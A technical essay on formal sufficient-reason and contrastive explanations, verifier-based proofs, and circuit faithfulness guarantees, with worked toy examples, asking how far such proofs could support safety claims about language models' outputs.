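# Formal sufficient-reason explanations of network internals as support for safety assurances

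## Sufficient reasons and how they are proved

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a computation that guarantees its output, whatever else changes. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the outputs of machine-learned models, developed the idea for classifiers, which take a list of features (such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan form) and return a label. Each explanation comes with a proof that its facts are sufficient. Later work has applied the idea to the intermediate values a neural network computes, which raises the question of whether such proofs could support claims about the safety of language models.

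A developer might trace one harmful answer to a handful of components inside a language model and find that switching them off removes the answer. This finding covers only one prompt. To extend it to untested prompts, the developer needs to specify a set of prompts, define precisely which outputs count as harmful, state a condition on the components, and prove that, for every prompt in the set, the condition determines whether the output is harmful. The main difficulty is covering every prompt, because a ten-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10^47 forms, which is too many to test.

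### Two kinds of reason

Let f be a model, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input to explain, and D the domain, meaning the set of inputs over which the claim is made. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if:

for every z in D: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x).

Many papers call this an abductive explanation, after abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Its counterpart is the contrastive reason, a set of features whose change can alter the output. S is a contrastive reason if:

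there is some z in D such that zᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside S, and f(z) ≠ f(x).

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a sufficient reason as an answer to "Why?" and a contrastive reason as an answer to "Why not?". For safety work, the quantifiers matter more than the questions, because a single example establishes a contrastive reason, while examples establish a sufficient reason only if they exhaust the domain.

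The condition f(z) = f(x) suits a classifier, where two labels are either the same or different. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) replaces this condition with a similarity test. A model with a numerical output passes if the output changes by no more than a stated tolerance. A similarity test would also work for a language model, provided someone can define it.

The set of all features is a sufficient reason for any output, as *FAME* (2026) points out, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for sufficient reasons that are small in one of two senses. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if it no longer guarantees the output once any element is removed. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer elements. Every smallest reason is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal reason need not be smallest. For example, for g = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at the input (1,1,1),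 the set {2,3} is subset-minimal because it guarantees the output 1 and neither element does so alone. It is not smallest, because {1} also guarantees that output.

Usage of "sufficient reason" varies a little. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) use the term only for subset-minimal sets. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) apply it to any set that carries the guarantee, and also define a looser version whose guarantee need only hold with a given probability. The wider usage is more convenient when proving the guarantee matters more than keeping the set small.

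### A three-variable example

Let f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), and let the input be (1,1,1), which gives output 1. Fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever the value of x₃, and fixing x₁ and x₃ at 1 keeps it at 1 whatever the value of x₂. Fixing only x₂ and x₃ is not sufficient, because the output is 0 when x₁ is 0. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are therefore {1,2} and {1,3}.

A contrastive reason here is a set of inputs that can be changed to turn the output to 0. Changing x₁ alone does this, and so does changing x₂ and x₃ together, but changing only x₂ or only x₃ does not. The subset-minimal contrastive reasons are therefore {1} and {2,3}.

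Darwiche and Hirth give a similar example. Their classifier admits a college applicant who has passed the entrance exam and has also either applied before, earned a good grade average or gained work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has poor grades and has worked. The exam and his earlier application together are one sufficient reason for admitting him, and the exam and his work experience together are another.

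The two families in the example determine each other, because each consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set of a family shares at least one element with every member of the family, and it is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. A minimal hitting set of {1} and {2,3} contains 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. The minimal hitting sets of {1,2} and {1,3} are, in turn, {1} and {2,3}. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the same relationship holds for every input and every model that can be represented in logic, building on Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis from the 1980s.

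A set S of features is sufficient for the output on an input x exactly when it includes at least one feature from every contrastive reason. If S misses some contrastive reason entirely, all the features in that reason are free to vary, and some variation of them changes the output, so fixing S does not guarantee the output. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input agrees with x on S but gets a different output, and the features on which it differs from x form a contrastive reason that S misses.

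Suppose the output 1 stands for a harmful answer and the developer has found the sufficient reason {1,2}. Forcing x₂ to 0 does not prevent the harmful answer, because {1,3} is also a sufficient reason. To prevent it, the developer would have to change a contrastive set, and can list all such sets only by first finding every sufficient reason or by searching for the contrastive sets directly.

### What a verifier does

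With three binary variables, one can check all eight rows by hand. For a neural network, one uses a verifier, a program that takes the network and a statement of the form "if the input satisfies this, the output satisfies that" and tries to determine whether the statement holds for every input in the domain. It either proves the statement, returns an input that violates it, or stops without an answer.

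To test whether a set S is sufficient, the verifier writes the network as a system of constraints, fixes the values of S, adds the negation of the output property, and checks whether the combined system has a solution. Any solution is a counterexample. If no solution exists, this proves by contradiction that S is a sufficient reason.

A toy network from Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, is small enough to follow through. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron applies the function ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0:

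h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network picks class 1 when h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and class 2 otherwise. At the input (1,1,3), the hidden values are h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0, so it picks class 1. The set {1,3} is a sufficient reason for this result. With x₁ fixed at 1 and x₃ at 3, h₁ is 5 and h₂ is ReLU(x₂ − 4), which is 0 for every permitted x₂. Class 2 would require 5 < 0, so there is no counterexample and the proof is complete. The set {1} alone is not sufficient, since the verifier can return the counterexample (1,4,0), where h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3 and the network picks class 2.

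The proof depended on the upper limit of 4. If x₂ can go up to 6, h₂ can reach 2, at which point 5 < 8 and the network picks class 2. The set {1,3} is then no longer a sufficient reason, even though the network is unchanged. Kolárik and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that training data are finite and that a network's behaviour far outside their range is unpredictable. That is reasonable for an explanation but less so for a safety claim, since an attacker can choose inputs outside the range.

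A verifier is sound if it reports a proof only when the statement is true, and complete if it also proves every true statement. The guarantee requires only soundness.

### Deleting features one at a time

Checking one candidate takes a single call to the verifier, and a simple procedure can find a good candidate without going through every subset. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) start with all the features fixed and go through them once. For each feature, they use the solver to check whether the other fixed values still guarantee the output without it. If they do, the feature is permanently freed; otherwise it stays fixed.

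On the three-variable example, in the order 1, 2, 3:

- Free x₁, keeping x₂ and x₃ fixed. The input (0,1,1) gives 0, so x₁ stays.
- Free x₂, keeping x₁ and x₃ fixed. The output is always 1, so x₂ goes.
- Free x₃ as well, keeping only x₁ fixed. The input (1,0,0) gives 0, so x₃ stays.

The result is {1,3}, after three calls. Starting with x₃ would have given {1,2}.

One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added to it. A feature that cannot be removed while many others are fixed therefore still cannot be removed when fewer are. For the same reason, one can confirm that a sufficient set is subset-minimal by removing one feature at a time from the full set, without testing every subset.

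The procedure returns a subset-minimal reason, which may be far from the smallest. Run on g = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) in the order 1, 2, 3, it discards x₁ first and then can't reduce {2,3} any further. Ignatiev and colleagues' second algorithm uses hitting sets to find the smallest reason. It starts with nothing fixed and uses each counterexample to constrain the next candidate. Suppose the solver first returns the counterexample (0,0,1). Any sufficient reason must then include 1 or 2. The algorithm tries {2}, and the solver returns (0,1,0), so the reason must also include 1 or 3. The smallest set that meets both conditions is {1}, and the solver proves that it is sufficient. On larger models the number of rounds can grow exponentially, which is why most practical methods compute subset-minimal reasons instead.

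The order of deletion affects the size of the explanation. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) runs the deletion procedure on image networks. It first ranks the pixels by how much each one affects the network's confidence, then tries to free the least influential first. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, against 294 for a random order. The system also keeps the counterexample behind every retained pixel, so each pixel in the explanation comes with an image showing how the prediction could have changed.

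The quality of the verifier also matters. When it cannot determine whether a feature is needed, the procedure keeps that feature, so the explanation grows and may no longer be subset-minimal, but the guarantee still holds. When Wu and colleagues replaced a complete verifier with a faster, incomplete one on the same digits, the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds and the average explanation size rose from 181 to 331 pixels.

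### Why the changes usually stay close to the input

The definition lets the free features take any value in the domain, which for an image includes every pattern of random noise. Few networks keep the same output across all these values, so the sufficient reason grows to include nearly the whole input.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) therefore requires the guarantee to hold only for inputs that agree with x on S and lie within a distance ε of x. The paper's example is a classifier that returns 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. At the input (1,1,1), if the features can take any real value, the only sufficient reason is all three features. If x₂ and x₃ can move by a total of at most 1, their sum cannot exceed 3. This is below the threshold of 4 when x₁ = 1, so {1} is sufficient by itself.

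The second motive is computational. Whether the output can change within ε of an input is the standard question in adversarial robustness, and researchers had already spent years building fast tools to answer it. Huang and Marques-Silva show that these tools can do the checking in the deletion procedure, and that the hitting-set duality still holds under the distance restriction. *FAME* (2026) uses "abductive explanation" to mean the distance-restricted form.

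The explanation depends heavily on the choice of ε. For one handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues found that at ε = 1% no change that small could alter the prediction, so every pixel was irrelevant and the explanation was empty. With larger ε, fewer pixels were irrelevant. They suggest showing how the explanation varies with ε and letting the user pick a value for the application.

There is no obvious way to define ε for words. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work on text classifiers let each word change only to one of its k closest neighbours, which makes the neighbourhood a finite list of texts. A proof over that list covers swapping words for near-synonyms, but not a user rewriting the whole request.

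### Where the theory came from

Two groups arrived at the idea independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, translated probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams that give the same answer on every input, and read explanations off the diagrams. They called these prime-implicant explanations, after the term in Boolean logic for a minimal set of conditions that makes a formula true. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, who came from constraint solving, avoided the diagram, which can be exponentially large. Their method required only that a solver could represent the model, so it also worked on neural networks. These networks were very small; Wu and colleagues mention a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. Darwiche and Hirth then adopted the name "sufficient reason" and used the full collection of such reasons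 to define when a decision is biased.

All of them were reacting to popular methods that explain a model by sampling its behaviour. LIME fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the outputs around one input. SHAP scores each feature using the Shapley value, a game-theoretic method for dividing a payoff among players. Anchors looks for a set of features that, when held fixed, almost always keeps the prediction the same, so its target is close to a sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth regard both LIME and Anchors as approximating sufficient reasons.

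The three-variable example shows how a score differs from a guarantee. With all eight inputs equally likely, the exact Shapley values at (1,1,1) are 11/24 for x₁ and 1/12 each for x₂ and x₃. That ranking is reasonable, but x₁ does not fix the output alone, even though its score is by far the highest, and we can't tell from the scores which features would fix the output when added to x₁. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, go further and argue that even exact Shapley values can rank a feature with no bearing on a prediction above one that has some.

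Wu and colleagues tested Anchors' explanations for 100 digit images and 100 traffic signs by keeping the selected regions and overlaying the rest of each image with other images from the same collection. Only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the traffic-sign explanations held through all 1,000 changes per image. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain that for a bank customer, such a failure means the same explanation can fit both an approved loan and a declined one.

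The critics of sampling methods develop the competing proof-based method, but they concede that sampling methods work on networks far too large for a verifier, because they only require running the model. Even on the small digit network, Anchors took 13 seconds per image, while the proof took 175.

### The parts of a language model

So far, this section has covered only the inputs of classifiers. Applying the same idea to the internals of a language model requires a few terms. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers use and modify. The numbers computed along the way are called activations.

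Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies over a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and passes it through a simple function such as ReLU, much like the hidden neurons in the toy network above. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a harmful answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred rounds.

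A circuit is a subgraph of the network, consisting of some heads and neurons and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. They usually test this by patching, which means running the model with the activations outside the circuit replaced by other values and checking whether the behaviour persists. The replacements may be zeros, averages over many texts, or activations recorded on a different prompt, and a circuit that passes with one choice can fail with another.

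## Two ways to state a sufficient reason about a network's internals

A sufficient reason for a classifier's output fixes some input features and lets the others vary. Inside a network, one has to choose what to fix. One option is to state a condition on the hidden activations, such as "this neuron is above zero", and prove that every input that meets the condition gets a certain kind of output. Another is to keep a circuit running, replace the activations outside it, and prove that the output hardly changes.

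### Conditions on activations

An activation condition links a pattern σ over the neurons at some layer l to a property P of the output. In the form that Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) gave it in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, the condition is valid if:

for every x in D: if σ holds at layer l when the network runs on x, then P holds of f(x).

Gopinath and colleagues use patterns that mark each neuron as on (its output is above zero), off (its output is zero) or unconstrained. A pattern can apply to many inputs because it allows a range of values, whereas an ordinary sufficient reason fixes exact ones. A condition's coverage, which they call support, is the share of the domain that meets it.

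Their worked example has two inputs and two layers of two neurons:

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), v₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
w₁ = ReLU(0.5v₁ − 0.2v₂), w₂ = ReLU(−0.5v₁ + 0.1v₂)

The network picks class 1 when w₁ > w₂. The pattern "v₁ on, v₂ off" guarantees class 1, because w₁ is then 0.5v₁, which is positive, and w₂ is 0. Neither half of the pattern is enough alone. The input (5.5, 4.5) turns v₁ on but also gives v₂ = 10, so the network picks class 2. The input (−1, 0) turns both neurons off, so w₁ and w₂ tie at 0.

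In the next layer, "w₁ on" is enough by itself to guarantee class 1. If w₁ is positive, 0.5v₁ exceeds 0.2v₂, which makes the sum inside w₂ negative and so sets w₂ to 0. On a disc centred on the origin, this condition covers about 44% of inputs, compared with 25% for the pattern on v₁ and v₂. Its coverage is higher because it holds for every class 1 input, but that also makes it nearly a restatement of the output. Gopinath and colleagues warn that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting for this reason. At the other extreme, a pattern can record the status of every neuron on a given input. The network is linear wherever that full pattern holds, which makes proofs easy, but the pattern may fit only the original input and a few near copies.

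A pattern that fits a dataset is only a candidate until a verifier proves it. For networks too large for a proof, Gopinath and colleagues suggest accepting a high probability of P given σ. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) allows patterns to use any numerical threshold, not just whether a neuron is on or off. Language models need this extension if their neurons use a smooth function instead of ReLU and therefore have no clear "off" state.

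### Circuits that suffice

For circuits, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two guarantees. Let C be the circuit, and let f_C(z; a) be the output when C runs on the input z while everything outside C has the values a. Let δ be a tolerance on the output (here it is a distance, not a probability). C is input-robust over a region Z if:

for every z in Z: ‖f_C(z; a) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ.

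The values a are the same for every input in Z, for example all zeros, and Z typically contains every input within some distance of a few chosen examples. An input-robust circuit can replace the whole network on any input in Z, provided the components outside the circuit are fixed at a.

C is patching-robust if, for every reference input x on a finite list:

for every a that the components outside C take on some input in Z: ‖f_C(x; a) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

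Here the circuit's input stays fixed while the rest of the network takes any values that inputs in the region can produce. This is closer to a sufficient reason, but it holds only at the listed reference inputs.

Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the components outside the circuit add an amount r to the output, and r ranges from −1 to 1 across the region. Setting r to 0 moves the output by at most 1, so the circuit is input-robust at a tolerance of 1. But if r is −1 on the reference input, patching in r = 1 from another input moves the output by 2, so the circuit is not patching-robust at that tolerance. If r is instead 5 on every input, patching in values from other inputs changes nothing, so the circuit is patching-robust even at a tolerance of 0. But setting r to 0 moves the output by 5, so the circuit is not input-robust at a tolerance of 1. Hadad and colleagues also consider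 circuits that meet both requirements at once, agreeing with the network for every input in one region and every patch drawn from another.

Keeping a circuit is also different from fixing its values. In a patched run, each circuit component recomputes its value from its inputs, some of which may come from patched components, so the circuit's activations can change from their original values. A sufficient reason in the strict sense would fix them at those original values.

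In *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), "certified" means that the circuit a search method finds is guaranteed to stay the same under small edits to the set of examples. Such a circuit may still disagree with the network.

### Hidden values do not vary freely

A sufficient reason must hold whatever the other values are, which is already an awkward requirement for input features. A loan applicant cannot be 20 years old with 30 years of employment, but a verifier that lets every feature vary independently will include that case. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, call the assumption that all combinations are possible "usually unsupportable". Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints between features can produce a very large number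 of redundant explanations.

Hidden activations are much more tightly constrained, because the network computes all of them from the same input. A hidden state is reachable if some input in the domain produces it. In Gopinath and colleagues' example, w₁ and w₂ are never both on, so the state w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 is unreachable. A verifier that checked only the last layer and allowed any non-negative values for w₁ and w₂ would return that state as a counterexample to "w₁ on" being a sufficient reason.

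A network that Hadad and colleagues use in one of their proofs shows how much the choice matters. It has one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = x
f(x) = h₁ − h₂ + h₃

All three units equal x, so the output is x too. Suppose we fix some of the units at their values on x and ask whether the output must stay the same. The answer depends on what the other units may do:

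| Units fixed | Others take values from inputs that also produce the fixed values | Others take their joint values from any input | Others vary independently from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | sufficient | not sufficient | not sufficient |
| h₃ | sufficient | sufficient | not sufficient |
| h₁, h₂ and h₃ | sufficient | sufficient | sufficient |

Each input x gives a different value of h₂, so fixing h₂ leaves only one possible input and the guarantee is trivially true. If h₂ stays fixed but h₁ and h₃ take their values from another input z, the output becomes 2z − x. Fixing h₃ instead keeps the output unchanged under this kind of patching, because h₁ and h₂ are always equal and cancel. If they could vary independently, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 would raise the output by 1.

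Activation conditions quantify over inputs, as in the first column, so they cover only reachable states, meaning those that some input produces. The same is true of the explanations that Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) define over an image classifier's hidden layer in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. Patching-robustness corresponds to the middle column. The patch and the circuit's original state are both reachable, but combining them may produce an unreachable state.

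Proving a claim over too many states is safe, since the proof also covers the reachable ones, but a verifier may reject a true claim about real inputs because it fails in a state that never occurs. Proving it over too few states is a more serious mistake. A proof limited to reachable states no longer applies if a developer steers the model by adding a vector to its activations, because this can push the model into states that no prompt produces.

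Moving from inputs to internal components can also break monotonicity, meaning that adding components to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. In the network above, h₃ is a faithful circuit when the other units are set to zero, because it outputs x. Adding h₁ changes the output to 2x. Deleting components in a single pass still produces a circuit that satisfies the guarantee, but this circuit may not be subset-minimal, because it may contain groups of components that could be removed together.

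Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity returns for circuits that are both input-robust and patching-robust if the patching region contains the input region and hidden values can be freely recombined. Free recombination means that if some components take their values from one input and others from another, some input produces the combined state. The three-unit network doesn't allow this, since no input gives both h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. The requirement is even harder to meet across layers. In a plain feed-forward network, each layer determines the next, so the first layer's values on one input can coexist with the second layer's values on another only if the second layer has the same values on both inputs, a condition few useful networks will satisfy.

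### Choosing the units

None of these definitions specifies what counts as a component. Hadad and colleagues let the user choose. They treat each neuron as a unit in a small digit classifier, and each convolutional filter (a detector that slides across the image) as a unit in their other networks. In Anani and colleagues' framework, the units can be neurons, attention heads or the connections between components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) work with single neurons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They think single neurons reflect the network's computation better than whole MLP blocks do, although using blocks would simplify the search.

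Coarser units make the search smaller. The digit classifier's 31 neurons have about two billion possible subsets, while the eight filters in Hadad and colleagues' smallest network have 256. But a circuit includes or excludes a large unit as a whole, so a circuit of attention heads can't separate two jobs that one head does.

A third choice is the learned feature, which is a direction in activation space. A separate model finds these directions by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few recurring parts. Features may be easier to interpret than neurons, but the sum usually doesn't match the activations exactly, so a proof that uses only the features applies to a slightly altered network. To make the proof apply to the original network, the developer has to include the leftover error as another component or prove a bound on its effect.

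### What "local" means

Papers often label claims about explanations "local" or "global", but they define these labels differently. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) call a sufficient reason local if it concerns one input, even though its guarantee covers every possible setting of the unfixed features. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that carries this guarantee for every input. In work on robustness, a local claim usually covers all inputs within a distance ε of a given one.

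Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it matches the network on a finite set of known inputs, and global if it matches on all inputs. Their paper also analyses "local sufficient reasons" for input features, where the guarantee covers every setting of the unfixed features. A reader who sees "locally sufficient" therefore has to check whether the guarantee covers all those settings or only a finite set of known inputs.

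The difference is easy to see in a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose the circuit is the first neuron, with the second set to zero. It matches the network exactly on the listed inputs 0, 0.5 and 1, so it is locally sufficient in Adolfi and colleagues' sense. But it fails when tested on every input within 0.2 of x = 1 with a tolerance of 0.1, because at x = 1.2 the network outputs 1.4 and the circuit outputs 1.2. Over all inputs, the gap grows without limit. Adolfi and colleagues connect failures of this type with "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit looks faithful on a test set but not beyond it.

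Hadad and colleagues use "locally minimal" in a separate sense, to mean that no single component can be removed. Bassan, Amir and Katz treat the phrase as another name for subset-minimal. Monotonicity makes the two properties equivalent for input features, but they can differ for circuits. For example, when removed units are set to zero, no single unit can be removed from the three-unit network h₁ − h₂ + h₃, but h₁ and h₂ can be removed together.

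### Defining the output property for generated text

A language model complicates both sides of the guarantee. On the input side, text is a sequence of discrete tokens, whereas most verifiers work with continuous values. One can let each token's embedding vary within a small region, and the proof would then hold for any real text whose embeddings fall inside those regions. But most points in a region correspond to no token, and if the regions contain no token embeddings except the original ones, the proof covers only the original prompt.

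A transformer computes a separate value for each neuron at every position in the text, so a condition such as "this neuron is on" must specify whether it applies to the last position, at least one position or all of them. The definition of a circuit must likewise specify whether it includes an attention head at every position or only at certain ones. The domain also needs a maximum length, because a proof for prompts of up to ten tokens does not cover longer prompts.

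On the output side, the simplest choice is to define P over the next token. "The top-scoring token is not t" has the same form as a claim about a classifier's label, and a verifier can check it by comparing logits. The guarantee still depends on which logits the requirement constrains. In their main classification experiments, Hadad and colleagues require only the logit of the correct class to stay within the tolerance. If the network gives the correct class a logit of 5 and another class 4, while the circuit gives them 4 and 6, the correct logit has moved by 1 but the circuit picks the wrong class. They also test a requirement that limits the change in every logit and one that keeps the winning class ahead of the runner-up. Limiting every change to δ guarantees the same winner only if its original lead exceeds 2δ.

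The next token is often a poor guide to the behaviour that matters for safety, because a harmful answer can begin with a harmless word. P can instead cover a bounded continuation, for example "none of the next 50 tokens completes a forbidden phrase". The verifier must then follow 50 rounds of generation. A proof about single tokens extends to the whole continuation only if the text always stays inside the domain and keeps meeting the activation condition as tokens are added.

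Another difficulty is that a model that samples randomly from the full distribution can produce any continuation, including the forbidden phrase, because the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. The claim that the model never produces the phrase is therefore false. The developer has to choose the highest-scoring token every time, exclude unlikely tokens, or replace "never" with an upper limit on the phrase's probability.

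Many harms cannot be defined by a list of forbidden phrases. Whether a text helps someone build a weapon depends on its meaning, so developers often use a judge, a second model that labels text harmful or harmless. P then becomes "the judge labels the continuation harmless". This property is precise because the judge is also a program, but the verifier has to analyse both models together, and the proof counts any harmful text that the judge labels harmless as safe. *Prophecy* can learn activation patterns from labels supplied by an outside source, which could be a judge. But to prove a pattern for such a property, the user has to state the property as constraints on the network's output, and a list of the judge's past labels does not provide those constraints.

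## What a proved explanation rules out and what it leaves open

A proof of why a model gave one harmful answer does little to show that the model cannot give another. This follows from the definitions alone, and a small invented example can show why.

### One harmful answer, nine harmful patterns

Imagine a language model with four internal features, each either on (1) or off (0):

- a: the user wants instructions
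- b: the topic is dangerous
- r: the model is going to refuse
- h: the model is copying out dangerous text from the prompt

The answer is harmful exactly when (a AND b AND NOT r) OR h.

A developer finds a harmful answer for which a = 1, b = 1, r = 0 and h = 0. The set {a=1, b=1, r=0} is a sufficient reason for the harm, because the answer stays harmful whatever the value of h. The set is also subset-minimal, because changing any one of its three values while h is 0 makes the answer harmless. It is the only subset-minimal reason for this answer, so it is about as good as an explanation can be.

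Four binary features can form 16 patterns, and nine of them are harmful. The developer's reason covers two of the nine, the observed pattern and the same pattern with h on. The other seven all produce harm through h alone. Searching for more sufficient reasons for the same decision would not reveal that h alone produces harm, because a sufficient reason can include only values that the input actually has, and here h is 0. The same limit applies to what Darwiche and Hirth call the "complete reason" for a decision, which is the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons.

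If the developer retrains the model so that r is always on when a and b are both on, the observed failure disappears, but every prompt that turns h on still gets a harmful answer.

### Proving the opposite statement

To rule out harm, the developer needs sufficient reasons for harmlessness. The example has three subset-minimal ones:

| Condition | Guaranteed output | Patterns covered, out of 16 |
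|---|---|---|
| a=1, b=1, r=0 | harmful | 2 |
| h=1 | harmful | 8 |
| b=0, h=0 | harmless | 4 |
| a=0, h=0 | harmless | 4 |
| r=1, h=0 | harmless | 4 |

Because the conditions overlap, the two for harm cover nine patterns in total and the three for harmlessness cover seven.

Each harmlessness condition contradicts both of the conditions for harm. This is a form of the hitting-set duality that *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved for explanations that are not tied to any observed input. In the example, contradicting {h=1} requires h=0, and contradicting {a=1, b=1, r=0} requires a=0, b=0 or r=1. Combining h=0 with each of these three options gives the three harmlessness conditions.

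All three conditions include h=0, so a developer who has never noticed h cannot state a valid one. A harmlessness condition has to block every route to harm, and the number of such conditions grows quickly as routes are added. Ten separate routes with three requirements each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 subset-minimal conditions, each listing ten values. A single combined statement that blocks the routes one by one would be easier to prove. For the four features, this is "h=0 AND (a=0 OR b=0 OR r=1)", which holds for exactly the seven harmless patterns.

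Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, treats a condition that describes the whole class as a trivial explanation, because it would be the same for every input in the class. That generality is an advantage for a safety claim, which has to hold for every input. A good safety claim therefore differs in form from a good explanation, which picks out what mattered in one case.

The negation of a sufficient reason for harmlessness is a necessary condition for harm. If b=0 and h=0 together guarantee a harmless answer, then every harmful answer has b=1 or h=1. But *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) applies "necessary" to a single decision, using "necessary reason" for a minimal set of an input's values that is essential to keeping the decision on that input. In one of its examples, a college rejects an applicant, and the failed interview is a necessary reason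 because both sufficient reasons for the rejection include it.

In this narrower sense, a=1, b=1 and r=0 are each necessary for the observed harmful answer, because changing any one of them makes that answer harmless. None of them is necessary for harm in general, since the pattern a=0, b=0, r=1, h=1 is harmful without any of them.

### Covering the domain

The three harmlessness conditions are true, but they do not make the model safe, since nine harmful patterns remain. The developer also has to prove that no input in the domain produces any of the nine. In the example, this means proving that h is always 0 and that r is 1 whenever a and b are both 1. A filter that rejects prompts containing dangerous text might ensure the first by shrinking the domain. Safety training might make the second true, but a verifier would still have to prove that it holds for every remaining input.

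Cooper and Amgoud call a fact like the second a dependency constraint and count coverage only over the inputs that the constraints allow. Given both facts, only seven patterns can occur, so the condition {b=0, h=0} covers four of seven instead of four of 16, and the three conditions together cover the whole domain.

Constraints can also produce reasons that are correct but fragile. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier returns 1 exactly when f₁ = 0, and a constraint rules out f₁ = 1 together with f₂ = 0. So f₂ = 0 guarantees the output 1, even though the classifier does not use f₂. Cooper and Amgoud discard this reason as superfluous because {f₁=0} covers more inputs. A developer could still use it in a valid safety argument, but the guarantee would depend entirely on the constraint, which might stop holding after further training or if someone edits the model's activations.

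A pattern's absence from a test set also does not prove that it is unreachable. Cooper and Amgoud show that one condition can cover every input that another covers in a sample, but not every input that the other covers in the full space. To prove coverage, a verifier has to show that every input in the domain meets at least one harmlessness condition.

### From a safe circuit to a safe network

When the proof concerns a circuit, the developer needs a way to carry the safety property over to the full network. Let Fₜ(x) be the network's logit for token t on input x, and let Cₜ(x) be the circuit's. Suppose a verifier has proved two things for every x in D:

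1. |Fₜ(x) − Cₜ(x)| ≤ δ for every token t.
2. Some allowed token v leads the forbidden token u in the circuit by more than 2δ, so Cᵥ(x) − Cᵤ(x) > 2δ.

In the worst case, the network's logit for v is lower than the circuit's by δ and its logit for u is higher by δ. Therefore:

Fᵥ(x) − Fᵤ(x) ≥ (Cᵥ(x) − δ) − (Cᵤ(x) + δ) = Cᵥ(x) − Cᵤ(x) − 2δ > 0.

The network never ranks the forbidden token first because an allowed token v, which can differ between inputs, always scores higher. Suppose the network's scores can differ from the circuit's by up to δ = 0.5. If the circuit gives v 4.0 and the forbidden token 2.8, the worst case in the network is 3.5 against 3.3, which is still safe. If the circuit gives the forbidden token 3.2 instead, the worst case is 3.5 against 3.7 and the guarantee is lost, even though the circuit itself never picks the forbidden token.

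The first requirement has to limit the forbidden token's logit as well as the allowed one's, so a safety property would not carry over from the circuits that Hadad and colleagues proved faithful only for the correct class's logit. If δ instead limits the Euclidean distance between the two full lists of logits, the gap between any two logits can change by at most √2·δ, so a lead of about 1.41δ is enough to keep the allowed token ahead.

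The same argument also limits the probability of u when a model samples its tokens. If v leads u by m in the circuit, then under the standard softmax formula the network gives u a probability of at most 1/(1 + e^(m−2δ)). With m = 10 and δ = 1, this is about 1 in 3,000 per token. Over 50 tokens, the chance that u appears at least once is at most 1.7%, provided the text stays inside the proved domain as it grows. That limit would probably be too high for a serious harm, so the circuit would need a larger margin.

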